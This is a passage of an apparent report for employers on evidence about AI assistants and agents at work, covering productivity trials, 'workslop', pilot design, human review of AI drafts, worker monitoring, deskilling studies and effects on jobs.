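Workers with access spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email. Those who used Copilot in more than half the weeks saved 3.6 hours, or 31% of their email time. They answered about as many conversations as before. Time in meetings didn't change, although people used Copilot most in Teams. Workers completed no more documents than before. An earlier analysis of the trial, *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), found as many firms where meeting time rose significantly as where it fell.

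Dillon and colleagues think that workers changed what they could change alone, such as how they handled email, while shorter meetings would have needed everyone's agreement. The typical participant had only one close colleague with Copilot, so the trial couldn't test what happens when a whole department has it and redesigns its work. Use ranged from 6% of weeks at one firm to 75% at another, and a worker's firm predicted their use better than their industry or earlier work habits did. A good result in one company or department may therefore be weak evidence about the next.

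The researchers counted minutes and documents in Microsoft's own software and didn't see any content, so they can't tell whether the emails got worse or took recipients longer to understand. The trial also tested an assistant in its first year of release. Readers can learn little from it about current AI agents that can complete a piece of work across several programs, except that people will still have to agree on what to do differently with the result.

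### Programmers: a slowdown that went out of date

Sceptics of AI often cite a trial by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. According to the abstract in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks on software projects they knew well. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were leading models in early 2025.

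Developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI (plausible range 2% to 39%). The result surprised nearly everyone, including the developers, who thought AI had made them faster. The experiment was careful but covered only a small group of experts, and employers can learn almost nothing from it about how fast developers work with the models on sale now.

METR (2026) tried to update the result with a second trial, which began in August 2025 and included 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers from the first trial finished tasks 18% faster with AI, and new recruits 4% faster, but both uncertainty ranges included zero. METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks the true gain was probably larger. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed held back tasks they didn't want to do without it, and one developer finished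 none of the tasks where AI was forbidden. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50. Some developers ran an AI agent on one task while working on another, so nobody could tell how long each task had taken.

An employer that waits too long to run a pilot will have the same difficulty. Once clerks are used to an AI agent, it is hard to find anyone who will work without it for three months. The billing desk's email system could at least assign cases automatically, so that clerks couldn't hold back the ones they would rather give to AI.

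More recent figures from inside AI companies suggest much larger gains, but there is no control group. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, infers from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled what a researcher there gets done. Others at METR disagree with this reasoning, which assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before. Even Kwa doesn't equate eight times the code with eight times the research, because coding is only part of the job.

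Experiments on AI agents in ordinary companies are only beginning. *Experimental Evidence of Agentic AI at Work*, a Harvard Business School trial registered for February 2026, compares different ways of developing agents in a large enterprise. It was due to run for ten days, which may be long enough to measure how well the agents perform but not how people's work adjusts to them. A large technology firm ran a longer trial, registered as *AI Tool Use, Take-Up, and Learning*, which randomised sales and support staff over several quarters of 2024 and 2025. Its outcomes include whether customers later do more business with the firm. Neither trial seems to have any published results yet.

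### Why a faster worker may not mean a faster company

A workflow can only go as fast as its slowest step. If clerks prepare 40 refunds a day instead of 25, but their supervisor can still approve only 25, customers get their money no sooner and the backlog grows by 15 cases a day.

Software teams have already seen the bottleneck move to human review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows the same developers for 28 months, through a company-wide mandate to use AI, until AI tools wrote most of their code.

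A company can clear such a backlog by adding reviewers, improving automatic checks or reviewing less. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that in public projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, people review changes written by AI agents less often than those written by humans and accept them faster. The share that gets a review has been rising. The comparison doesn't establish why the two differ, and agents may be getting the simpler changes, but an employer should find out whether its own reviewers are still checking changes properly.

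AI-generated work can also slow down the colleagues who receive it. Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025) reports that researchers at Stanford and BetterUp, a company that sells leadership coaching, coined the word "workslop" for AI-generated work that "appears polished but lacks real substance". The sender saves time, but the recipient has to interpret the document, correct it or start again. If someone saves 20 minutes on a report and three colleagues each spend an extra 15 minutes dealing with it, the company loses 25 minutes overall, even though the sender's productivity figures improve.

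In an online survey of 1,150 full-time American desk workers in August and September 2025, BetterUp found that 40% believed they had received workslop in the past month. Respondents estimated that it made up 15.4% of the work they received, and managers reported it more often than other staff. Each incident took about two hours to deal with, according to Entrepreneur's *AI-Generated Workslop Is a $9 Million Productivity Problem, Say Stanford Researchers*. About half the respondents thought less of the colleague who had sent it. The Decoder's *AI-generated "workslop" is costing companies millions and hurting team morale, study finds* reports that most workslop came from coworkers, but 18% went from staff to their managers.

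These figures are respondents' impressions. Nobody examined the documents or checked whether AI had written them, and people may now blame AI for bad memos that a colleague wrote unaided. The figures also seem implausible in combination. Someone who receives 20 documents a week would get about three pieces of workslop and lose six hours to them, enough for most managers to notice. BetterUp sells a remedy, and one of its pages gives the sample as 1,004 instead of 1,150. The survey is good evidence that many workers resent such documents, but weak evidence of how much time they lose to them.

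An employer can measure this better in its own pilot. The people who receive the team's work can log how long they spend on each item and how often they have to ask what it means, without knowing which items involved AI. Using AI can also shift work away from recipients. At Alibaba, customers wrote shorter messages and sent fewer photos when the staff serving them used the assistant.

Workers keep some of the time that AI saves them. *The impact of GenAI on jobs, productivity and work organization* (Merola, Ernst and colleagues, 2026), a review for the International Labour Organization, the UN's labour agency, describes a survey of 5,512 Korean workers. Those who used generative AI saved an average of 3.8% of their working time, but the people who saved the most reported little increase in output. Some of the time went to other tasks and some to breaks or private activities at work. An employer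 may count those breaks as a loss, but they could also make a day of harder cases bearable.

Merola and colleagues also cite a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four rich countries. About 70% of their firms used AI, yet more than 80% said it had made no difference to productivity or employment over the past three years. Most of those three years came before today's AI agents, and the executives used AI for only an hour and a half a week on average.

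Some companies do see gains. In *Canaries in the Gold Mine*, Babina, He and Jiang (2026) find that investment in AI raises firms' productivity by helping them build lasting knowledge of how to do their own work. Finding the right place for AI may be part of the difficulty. In *Mapping AI into Production*, an experiment with 515 fast-growing start-ups, Kim, Kim and Koning (2026) told some firms how others had reorganised production around AI, and the firms they told found 44% more uses for it. Both results fit the idea that a company gains more from changing the workflow than from handing out licences, though start-ups can reorganise far more easily than a council or a hospital.

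### How a pilot can mislead

The most common problem with pilots is that they rely on volunteers, who tend to like new tools, learn them quickly and forgive their faults. A company that tests its billing agent on only its four keenest clerks won't learn how well it works for the others. It can still start with volunteers if it recruits twice as many as it needs and draws lots to decide who uses the agent, as the firms in Microsoft's trial did. That makes the comparison between the two groups fair, but the result still applies only to the sort of people who volunteer.

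Workers can use a tool more or less while it is new than they do later. In Microsoft's trial, 55% of workers used Copilot when they first got it, but only about 37% did in a typical week of the last two months. Alibaba's staff used their assistant more each week as they got used to it. A two-week pilot would have overestimated interest in Copilot and underestimated interest in Alibaba's assistant. The company should look at the pilot's last month separately and treat the first month as practice.

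Vendor-chosen measures, such as drafts generated, log-ins and lines of code, tend to rise when people use the product, whether or not customers benefit. More serious measures can also mislead. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* cites research on 16,223 Microsoft engineers, who submitted about 40% more code changes in the weeks when they used AI most. AI may have made them more productive, or they may have used it most when they had a lot of code to write.

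Asking people how much time they saved is easy but unreliable. The developers in METR's first trial overestimated the effect of AI on their speed by about 40 percentage points. The 11 hours a week that Somerset's social workers reported saving is also a self-estimate. It may be right, but the council shouldn't plan caseloads around it until somebody has timed the work.

Better survey questions help a little. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers and asked separately about speed and value. The typical respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI but to produce only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. The gap may arise because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as building an attractive dashboard that nobody needs. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier mistake, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR recommends surveying managers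 or productivity researchers in preference to the people who do the work, though a manager who chose the tool is unlikely to be neutral.

Recordings of actual work have similar limits. METR (2026) used transcripts of seven staff members working with a coding agent in January 2026 to estimate that the agent-assisted tasks would have taken 1.5 to 13 times as long without it. The researcher regards this as a soft upper limit on the real gain because the estimate excludes work people did without the agent.

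### Ending the pilot

Many pilots continue by default, because the licence renews and new staff learn only the new method. Other employers decide before the results are in. Alibaba gave its assistant to all its customer-service staff on 20 February 2024, the day after the four-week test finished. One of the test's measures was whether customers came back within three days, so the last of those figures couldn't have arrived yet. A few more weeks of analysis might have led Alibaba to treat its best performers differently.

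The governing group should therefore write down what will happen before the pilot starts. For the team with 1,000 cases a week, the rules might be:

| Measure | Expand | Revise and test again | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total hours, including other teams' | At least 15% lower | 5% to 15% lower | Less than 5% lower |
| Cases wrong in a scored sample | No more than now | Up to one percentage point more | More than that |
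| Overtime and reported strain | No worse | Worse for one group | Worse for most of the team |
| Beginners' results without AI | As good as the comparison group's | Slightly worse | Clearly worse |

The row with the worst result determines the decision. Under these rules, the team's 10% saving would lead to a second round, perhaps with the AI limited to the kinds of case that needed the least rework. The thresholds are a matter of judgement, and a company that wants faster replies more than lower costs could set the required saving at zero. It should decide this before the pilot, because people often claim after a disappointing result that saving hours was never the goal.

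One serious error, such as a letter that cuts off a vulnerable customer's electricity, should pause the pilot immediately. The contract should let the company leave without penalty when the pilot ends, and the AI's access should expire on the decision date unless the group votes to extend it. Someone will then have to call a meeting to keep the tool, which is a much stronger incentive to look at the results than a calendar reminder.

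If the group expands the tool, it can keep sending a random tenth of cases through the old method. The team gives up some of its saving, but the comparison will show whether a model update has made results better or worse, and staff will still know how to handle a case when the software is down.

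## Running the new workflow: oversight, monitoring and skills

Suppose the pilot went well and the billing desk now uses its AI agent every day. Clerks read each draft before it goes out, and the governing group has turned to other projects. Over the next year, the clerks may start to read less carefully, managers may find new uses for the logs, and beginners may become clerks who can't work without the agent. These changes can happen without anyone deciding on them, so the company has to keep checking for them.

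### How approval becomes a formality

A reviewer with 200 decisions to make in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each, with no breaks, meetings or phone calls. If a proper check takes seven minutes, as it did for the pilot team with 1,000 cases a week, one person can do 68 a day. Unless the employer finds two more reviewers or sends fewer decisions to review, most approvals will be made without a proper check.

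More time helps only if the reviewer uses it. If the agent gets one draft in 25 wrong, reading each one closely soon feels like a waste of time. Approving a draft takes one click, while rejecting it means giving a reason and writing the reply by hand. The log records a name and a time either way. People in this position tend to accept what the machine proposes even when the account on the screen contradicts it. This is called automation bias.

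Wu and colleagues point out that sign-off rules and audit trails depend on reviewers still being able to judge what they sign. They argue that reviewers lose this competence unless employers give them enough real review work and exposure to AI failures. Competence is harder to maintain as the agent improves, because reviewers see fewer failures. Each of the desk's twelve clerks checks about 23 routine drafts a week, so at a 4% error rate a clerk sees roughly one bad draft a week. At 0.5%, a clerk would see one about every two months and could easily miss it.

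The employer should time a sample of careful checks and use the result to cap how many decisions one person reviews in a day. Drafts above the cap can wait or go to another trained clerk. Without a cap, reviewers spend less time on each check in a busy week, and nobody notices because the approvals still arrive on schedule.

### Testing reviewers with planted errors

A 99% approval rate could mean that the agent is excellent or that reviewers are approving drafts without reading them. A better test is to plant errors in the drafts and count how many the reviewers catch. Airports test security staff this way, using software that sometimes adds a fake weapon to the X-ray image of a real bag.

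The billing desk could run the test like this:

1. Collect real mistakes from the pilot and copy them into otherwise ordinary drafts. Include subtle ones, such as a correct rule applied to the wrong date.
2. Mix about five a week into the normal queue, so that they stay rare.
3. Have the email system hold any planted draft that a clerk approves, so that no customer receives it, and show the clerk the error straight away.
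4. Count the errors caught and the correct drafts that clerks wrongly changed, because a clerk who rejected everything would catch every error.

After ten weeks, the desk has tested its clerks on 50 planted errors. If they caught 30, the catch rate is 60%, with a 95% interval of roughly 46% to 72%, so the desk may be missing anywhere from just over a quarter to just over half of errors. Planting 200 errors would narrow the interval to about 53% to 67%, but would take most of a year at this pace.

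The effect of a 60% catch rate depends on how often the agent is wrong. With 4% of 280 weekly drafts wrong, there are about 11 bad drafts a week, and four or five would reach customers. If the clerks used to get 6% of these disputes wrong by themselves, about 17 bad replies went out each week. Customers may be better off now, unless the remaining errors are more serious. The group should know how many bad replies reach customers before it gives the agent more authority.

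The test can't rank individual clerks because each would see only about four planted errors. A clerk who catches two of them could have a true catch rate anywhere between 15% and 85%. The company should agree the test with the clerks' representatives and report results for the whole desk. It should also tell clerks that planted errors exist, even though this will probably make them more careful than usual.

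The response to a low score should depend on its cause. If clerks miss most of the errors in the week the bills go out, they need more time. If they keep missing the same rule, they need training, and if the right figure is on a screen they can't open, they need access to it.

### Overruling the software

A clerk who finds an error also needs the authority to act on it without being penalized. Time spent on a rejected draft shouldn't count against a daily target. If the clerk overrules the agent in good faith and is wrong, the company should correct the reply and leave the mistake out of the clerk's appraisal. A manager who reverses the clerk's decision should have to write down why. These protections matter most where the reviewer is blamed for errors, as British social workers are for AI-drafted notes.

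No rejections at all is a warning sign. If clerks reject nothing for a month while the weekly sample shows a 4% error rate, they have stopped reading or no longer think rejecting is worth the trouble. If one clerk rejects far more than the others, someone should look at the cases before judging the clerk, who may be handling the difficult ones.

An incident report can be very short, covering only what the agent wrote, what was wrong, who noticed and whether a customer received it. Clerks should also report errors they caught in time. If a clerk finds, for example, that the agent gives customers 30 days to dispute a late fee when the rule allows 14, the workflow's owner should see the report the same day so that the search for other affected customers can start. The governing group can read a monthly summary, and should compare the number of reports with the results of the planted-error test,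 because fewer reports may mean fewer errors or just less reporting.

The desk should also practise working without the agent. One practice day a month would take about 5.6 extra hours and give each clerk four or five routine disputes to handle from scratch. It would also test the outage plan, which assumes nine minutes per dispute. If the clerks have slowed to 13 minutes, a day's 56 disputes would take about 12 hours instead of 8.4, and the plan would need more people.

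### Watching the AI or watching the worker

An employer has to monitor an AI agent, but the employer can use the same log to monitor the person using the agent. The table shows how little has to change to turn one kind of monitoring into the other.

| What the company wants to know | Data it needs | How the data becomes a score for the worker |
|---|---|---|
| Are the drafts getting worse? | Share of drafts changed, by week and model version | A clerk who corrects many drafts looks slow |
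| Do clerks have time to check? | Average checking time for the whole desk | A ranking by minutes per draft |
| Which cases does the agent get wrong? | Type of case and type of correction | Errors missed by each clerk |
| Are the licences worth paying for? | Number of people using the agent each month | Log-ins in the annual appraisal |

Nothing in the middle column requires a name. If security staff need names to investigate a data leak, the company can keep them in a separate file that nobody opens without a worker representative present.

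Software that watches or directs workers is already common. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* summarises a 2025 survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. In the United States, 90% said their firm used at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, compared with an average of 79% across France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan. The definition is very broad, since a single shift-planning program counts even if it doesn't use AI. But over three quarters of US managers reported at least ten of the 15 kinds of tool in the survey. In the four European countries, 67% of firms used software to monitor workers, but only 35% used it to evaluate them.

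Managers mostly like these tools. Six in ten said the software improved their decisions, and *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025), the full paper on the survey, adds that managers thought it made their jobs more satisfying. But nearly two thirds of those who used the tools had at least one concern about them. The most common was unclear accountability for wrong decisions (28%), followed by difficulty in following the software's logic and poor protection of workers' health (27% each). Difficulty in following the logic undermines human review, because managers are often the ones expected to do it.

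Nearly 90% of managers said their firm had at least one safeguard. Guidelines were the most common, and almost two thirds said the firm consulted workers or their representatives. The OECD finds this encouraging but wants research on whether the safeguards work. Some scepticism is reasonable, because the survey asked managers and not the people they manage, and even a short policy emailed to staff once could count as guidelines.

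Workers give lower figures than firms do. Eurofound, the EU's agency for living and working conditions, reports in *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026) that 19% of employees surveyed in 2024 said a computer program monitored their performance, 18% said one allocated their tasks and 10% said one set their hours. Much of the gap arises because a firm counts as a user even if it monitors only one department. Some workers may also not know that software monitors them.

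Employees under algorithmic management reported heavier demands and more job strain, which Eurofound defines as demands that exceed resources such as autonomy and support. Performance monitoring had the most consistent link with poor health and well-being. Monitored employees with job strain reported more exhaustion, more work-family conflict, and less engagement than either factor alone would predict, though the additional effect was small. Software that allocated tasks had no such additional effect when combined with job strain.

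A single survey can't establish whether monitoring causes strain or whether employers monitor jobs that were already stressful, such as answering complaints. The effect may also depend on where people work. In *Job quality and the platformisation of regular work*, Mariscal De Gante Martin, Gonzalez Vazquez and Fernandez Macias (2026) found that digital monitoring and algorithmic management in ordinary jobs were linked to lower autonomy and more intense work almost only in the EU's central and eastern members. They think stronger labour institutions protected workers further west, which is plausible, although the countries also differ in many other ways. Employers can most safely assume that performance monitoring needs the strongest justification of the three uses.

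### Usage dashboards and compulsory AI

Some employers go beyond counting who uses AI and require staff to use it. In a memo he published in April 2025, Shopify's chief executive, Tobi Lütke, told staff that using AI was now a basic expectation and would be part of performance reviews. Teams that wanted more people would first have to show why AI couldn't do the work. That August, Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, said on a podcast that he had given engineers about a week to start using AI coding tools and had fired some who hadn't done so and had no good reason.

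The employer's case is stronger than it sounds. People can't judge a tool they have never used, and many need weeks of practice before it saves them any time. Habits also spread between colleagues, which may be why use of Copilot varied so much between firms in Microsoft's trial. A clear rule can help someone who worries that colleagues will think less of them for using AI, and it may draw people away from unapproved tools.

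There seems to be little evidence that separates the effect of requiring staff to use an AI tool from the effect of the tool itself. The existing evidence weighs against requiring everyone to use one, since Alibaba's best customer-service staff got worse ratings with an AI assistant. A usage target can also reward careless work, because a clerk who approves drafts without reading them would still meet it.

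A fairer rule would require everyone to attend training and try the tool for a month, and then let them choose case by case whether to use it. The company could still track use across the whole team. If an experienced clerk stops using the agent for one kind of dispute, a manager should ask why, because the clerk may have found a fault.

### Faster tools and fuller days

AI can intensify work even where nobody has to use it. Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye, of the University of California, Berkeley, studied an American technology company with 200 employees for eight months. The company offered everyone AI subscriptions but didn't make people use them, according to ITPro's *AI isn't making work easier, it's intensifying it*. In an interview with Laura Counts of the university's business school, Ye described watching people work on site, sitting in on meetings and holding more than 40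 interviews with staff in different departments about how their work had changed.

People took on tasks that colleagues used to do or that nobody would have attempted. They sent prompts at lunch, before meetings and in the evening, so the natural pauses in the day disappeared. Many also kept several pieces of work going at once, with AI running in the background while they reviewed code or sat in a meeting. They described momentum and new ability while they worked, but some later felt busier, more stretched and less able to switch off. Ye thinks this can become a cycle, because managers come to expect the extra output that people first produced out of enthusiasm.

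The study covers a single technology company, has no comparison group and relies on observation and interviews instead of measured hours. Ranganathan and Ye also described it as research in progress. Its subjects could choose to take on more work, which a call agent with a fixed queue cannot do. Some of the Korean workers in the survey described by the International Labour Organization's review instead spent part of the time they saved on breaks. The risk of work intensifying therefore depends on the job and the employer.

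This could happen at the billing desk without any overtime. The clerks now spend 78 of their 120 hours a week, or 65%, on difficult disputes. If the agent frees 28 hours and the company fills them with more difficult disputes, the share rises to 88%, and the easy cases that used to give people a rest are gone. Aloisi and De Stefano also warn that employers may raise targets because AI supposedly makes workers faster, while the workers spend much of the day correcting its output.

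Ranganathan and Ye recommend what they call an AI practice, in which teams pause before major decisions to look for a counterargument, deal with AI output in batches instead of as it arrives, and protect time to talk to each other. Ye doesn't report a trial of these habits, and they put much of the burden on teams that don't set their own workload. The company can act more directly by limiting how many difficult disputes a clerk gets in a day, switching off the agent's notifications outside working hours, and repeating the baseline questions about strain every three months.

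### What happens to unaided skill

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues at four centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. The researchers compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced the system with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The same 19 doctors did all the examinations, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

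The share of examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% interval: 1.6 to 10.5). The result was alarming because the doctors had an average of 28 years' experience and the change took only months.

But the study didn't randomly assign patients to the periods before and after, and the two groups differed, for instance in how many were women. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the differences they could measure. Zhou also notes that the study didn't report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find. The average number of adenomas per examination didn't fall significantly, and detection of advanced ones hardly changed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of such deskilling only in this study.

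A newer Norwegian trial found no such effect (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before AI, with AI, and after the researchers had taken it away. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

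| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI. After Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than before. The trial was too small to rule out a modest decline, and three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The trial is still better evidence than the Polish study, because it was planned in advance and followed each doctor through all three phases. A study of six doctors by Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that training with AI improved the quality of trainees' later work. Together, the colonoscopy studies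 don't support a confident claim that AI makes experts worse.

The evidence on people learning something new is more worrying. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial, run for Anthropic, with 52 programmers, most of them professionals or freelancers. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a programming library they had never used. Half had access to an AI assistant that could write the complete answer. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

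The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%, according to Anthropic. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17. The gap was largest on questions about finding faults in code, the skill a reviewer needs most. The AI group wasn't significantly faster on average, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. Everyone in the AI group finished both tasks, but four of the 26 people without AI did not.

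How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. Four participants let it write everything, finished in 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39% on the quiz. Seven asked only about concepts, fixed their own errors, took 22 minutes and scored 65%. Another four repeatedly asked the AI to find and fix faults. They were the slowest, at 31 minutes, and scored lowest, at 24%. These groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so those who learned more may simply have been more curious. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, and the assistant ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Shen and Tamkin suspect that agents, which need fewer questions from the user, would reduce learning further.

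An experiment with an agent partly supports them. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a small game, some with an agent that edited their code and others with a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples. Students with the agent worked faster and more accurately but understood their own code much less. Those who pasted in the instructions and accepted every edit tended to understand it least. Beginners with the agent produced code as accurate as that of more skilled students but scored worse on understanding it, so a manager looking only at the finished work couldn't tell which of them was fit to supervise the agent.

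### How Anthropic changed its own work

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, has also studied Claude's effects on its own staff. It surveyed 132 engineers and researchers in August 2025, interviewed 53 of them and analysed 200,000 records of work with its coding agent (Anthropic, 2025). Staff said they used Claude in 59% of their work and were 50% more productive. They estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude wouldn't have been done without it, which resembles the widening of jobs that Ranganathan and Ye observed.

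Engineers had mostly decided for themselves how to divide their work with AI. They handed over tasks that were dull, low in stakes or easy to check, and kept design and decisions that depended on knowing the organisation. Over half said they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work. One estimated that their work had shifted 70% or more towards reviewing and revising code instead of writing it.

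Some staff were uneasy that they were losing what fixing hard faults by hand used to teach them about the whole system, because Claude now took them straight to the problem. Staff also worried about what Anthropic calls the "paradox of supervision", in which people need coding skill to supervise Claude but may lose it by relying on Claude. About half reported no change in how they worked with colleagues, but others asked colleagues far fewer questions. One senior engineer was sad that junior staff came by less often, but admitted that they now got better answers and learned faster.

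The survey wasn't anonymous, keen users were probably more likely to reply, and the company sells the product. Its figures are also well out of date. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (2026) reports from a securities filing that daily code per engineer in the third quarter of 2026 was over 45 times the 2024 level. Kwa cited only an eightfold rise for the previous quarter, so the two figures probably count different things or use different baselines. If checking one engineer's daily code took 20 minutes in 2024, checking 45 times as much would take 15 hours at the same pace. People can't be reading all the code as they used to, so oversight must depend increasingly on automatic checks, other AI models and sampling.

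Anthropic said in 2025 that it was looking at collaboration, professional development and new career paths, and expected to share firmer plans in 2026. Since then, it has published far more about how much code Claude writes than about whether Anthropic's engineers can still judge that code.

### Skills worth losing, and ways to keep the rest

Several of Anthropic's engineers disagreed that fading skills are a problem. One agreed that their skills were declining but said, "I just don't need them anymore!" Another pointed out that people who talk of getting rusty are assuming that programming will return to the way it was. Few programmers today can manage a computer's memory by hand, and hardly anyone sees this as a crisis. A similar argument arises in medicine, where an expert quoted by the Science Media Centre noted that AI still finds more cancers overall, so some people will ask why a doctor's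 unaided skill matters. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which detection rose from 36.7% to 44.7% with AI.

People also gain skills. Choudhuri (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft about what AI let them do that they couldn't do before. Faster work was the most common theme (45%), but 37% described work that had been beyond their reach and 12% described new kinds of work, such as building and directing agents. The question invited positive answers, and developers who feel able to do something may not be able to judge the result. Choudhuri similarly argues that AI supplies skill faster than it can reliably judge its own work.

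An employer can let staff lose a skill once they no longer need it to check the AI, to work through an outage, or to learn harder tasks. Billing clerks can forget the wording of the standard letters, but they still need to know the rules on late payments. A hospital can worry less about how well its staff spot abnormalities without AI if the AI works well and is always available, but not if some rooms don't have it.

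For the skills that have to stay, employers and professions are trying several remedies:

- Some of Anthropic's engineers occasionally do a task without AI even when they know Claude could manage it. This is cheap, but a busy person will skip it unless the employer sets aside the time.
- European endoscopists have written a *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*, which covers preparation, training and how doctors maintain their competence. It rests on a formal process for reaching agreement among experts, not on a trial.
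- Beginners who don't write their own reply first can ask the agent to explain each draft. The better scores in Shen and Tamkin's trial fit this advice but don't prove that it works.
- Balepur and colleagues suggest that makers of coding agents should discourage lazy prompts and write simpler code. An employer can ask for this when it chooses a product.

Usage data won't show whether any of this is working. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that such data mostly capture people applying skills they already have, while controlled studies can measure learning but not at the scale of a workforce. The billing desk is small enough to measure learning directly by continuing the pilot's monthly test, in which beginners work without the agent. Someone should supervise the test in person, because in the first pilot of Shen and Tamkin's trial, 35% of the people who weren't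 allowed to use AI used it anyway.

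## Jobs, pay and the time saved

If the billing desk keeps a third of its routine disputes for beginners, the AI agent saves about 19 hours a week. That is roughly half a full-time job, but it is spread across twelve clerks, at about 95 minutes each. Unless the company decides how to use the time, other work will probably fill it.

The company can choose among seven uses, or combine them. The figures below assume $40 an hour and leave out the licence fee.

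| Use of the time | At the billing desk | Who gains | Who may lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| More output | Up to 29 more difficult disputes a week | The company and waiting customers | Clerks, whose days get harder |
| Better quality | Time to ring customers about hard cases | Customers | The budget holder, who sees no saving |
| Shorter hours | 95 minutes less a week each, at the same pay | Clerks | The company, if cover gets thin |
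| Higher pay | $63 a week each | Clerks | The owners |
| Redeployment | One clerk spends half the week in another team | The other team, and the clerk if the work suits | The clerk, if the new work leads nowhere |
| Fewer hires | A half-time clerk replaces the next full-timer to leave | The company | People looking for a first job |
| Dismissal | One clerk goes | The company | The clerk, and the colleagues who take over the work |

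Dismissing a clerk makes little sense here, because the small savings across the team add up to less than one full-time job. A full-time clerk works 40 hours a week and the team saves 19, so the other eleven would have to take on the remaining 21 hours, or nearly two hours each.

The company should decide in stages. Before the mapping starts, it can tell the clerks which uses it has ruled out and who will choose among the rest. Before the pilot, it should set the rule for dividing any saving, because once the finance department sees 19 spare hours, it will count them in next year's budget. The company can set the amounts only after the pilot's full count. Any dismissals should wait longer, until the desk has worked with the agent through several billing weeks and an outage.

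### What employers have done so far

Most employers that use AI say they haven't cut jobs because of it. Soon (2026), in *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence Among Firms*, reports on a survey of 2,560 private employers that Singapore's Ministry of Manpower carried out between January and March 2026. Firms already piloting or using AI, about a fifth of the total, described these changes:

| Change after adopting AI | Share of these firms |
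|---|---|
| Redesigned job roles | 18.9% |
| Created new AI-related jobs | 13.9% |
| Moved workers to new roles | 11.2% |
| Hired less | 8.5% |
| Changed their use of contract or outsourced workers | 8.2% |
| Reduced headcount | 6.2% |

The *Inaugural Release of Report on Adoption of Artificial Intelligence Among Firms*, from Singapore's Ministry of Manpower, finds no sign of widespread job displacement. That is fair for early 2026, but the table counts firms, not jobs, so a firm that cut one post counts as much as one that cut a thousand. Some firms may also have dropped contractors, who don't appear in their headcount. Singapore's redundancy statistics can't show how many jobs were cut because of AI, since the ministry includes those cuts in "business restructuring", the reason for 60% to 70% of retrenchments since 2024.

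The New York Fed's regional survey had similar results. In Liberty Street Economics' *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026), 4% of service firms that use AI said they had laid off workers because of it in the past six months. About 15% had hired fewer people than they otherwise would have, 13% had hired more, and just over a third had retrained staff. The same article puts the layoff figure at 10% in 2024 and 1% in 2025, so the latest rise may not be a trend. Firms also seem to overestimate their own future layoffs. Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Leads to Retraining, not Replacing, Workers* (2025) reports that 13% of service firms expected AI layoffs within six months, far more than have reported any since.

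Counts of AI layoffs leave out hiring freezes. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) makes this point about Goldman Sachs' count of 208,000 American layoffs between May 2023 and October 2026, which includes only announced cuts that employers attributed to AI. The monthly numbers also vary widely. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 38,579 AI-related cuts in May 2026 and 1,265 in October. In November, employers announced 75,321 cuts of all kinds (Blumenfeld, *Challenger Report*, 2026) and blamed AI for 28% of them, or about 21,000 (Inland News Today, *November layoffs highest in years, report says*, 2026). AI's ability to replace workers can't have grown sixteenfold in a month, and the counts depend on when companies announce cuts and which reason they prefer to give.

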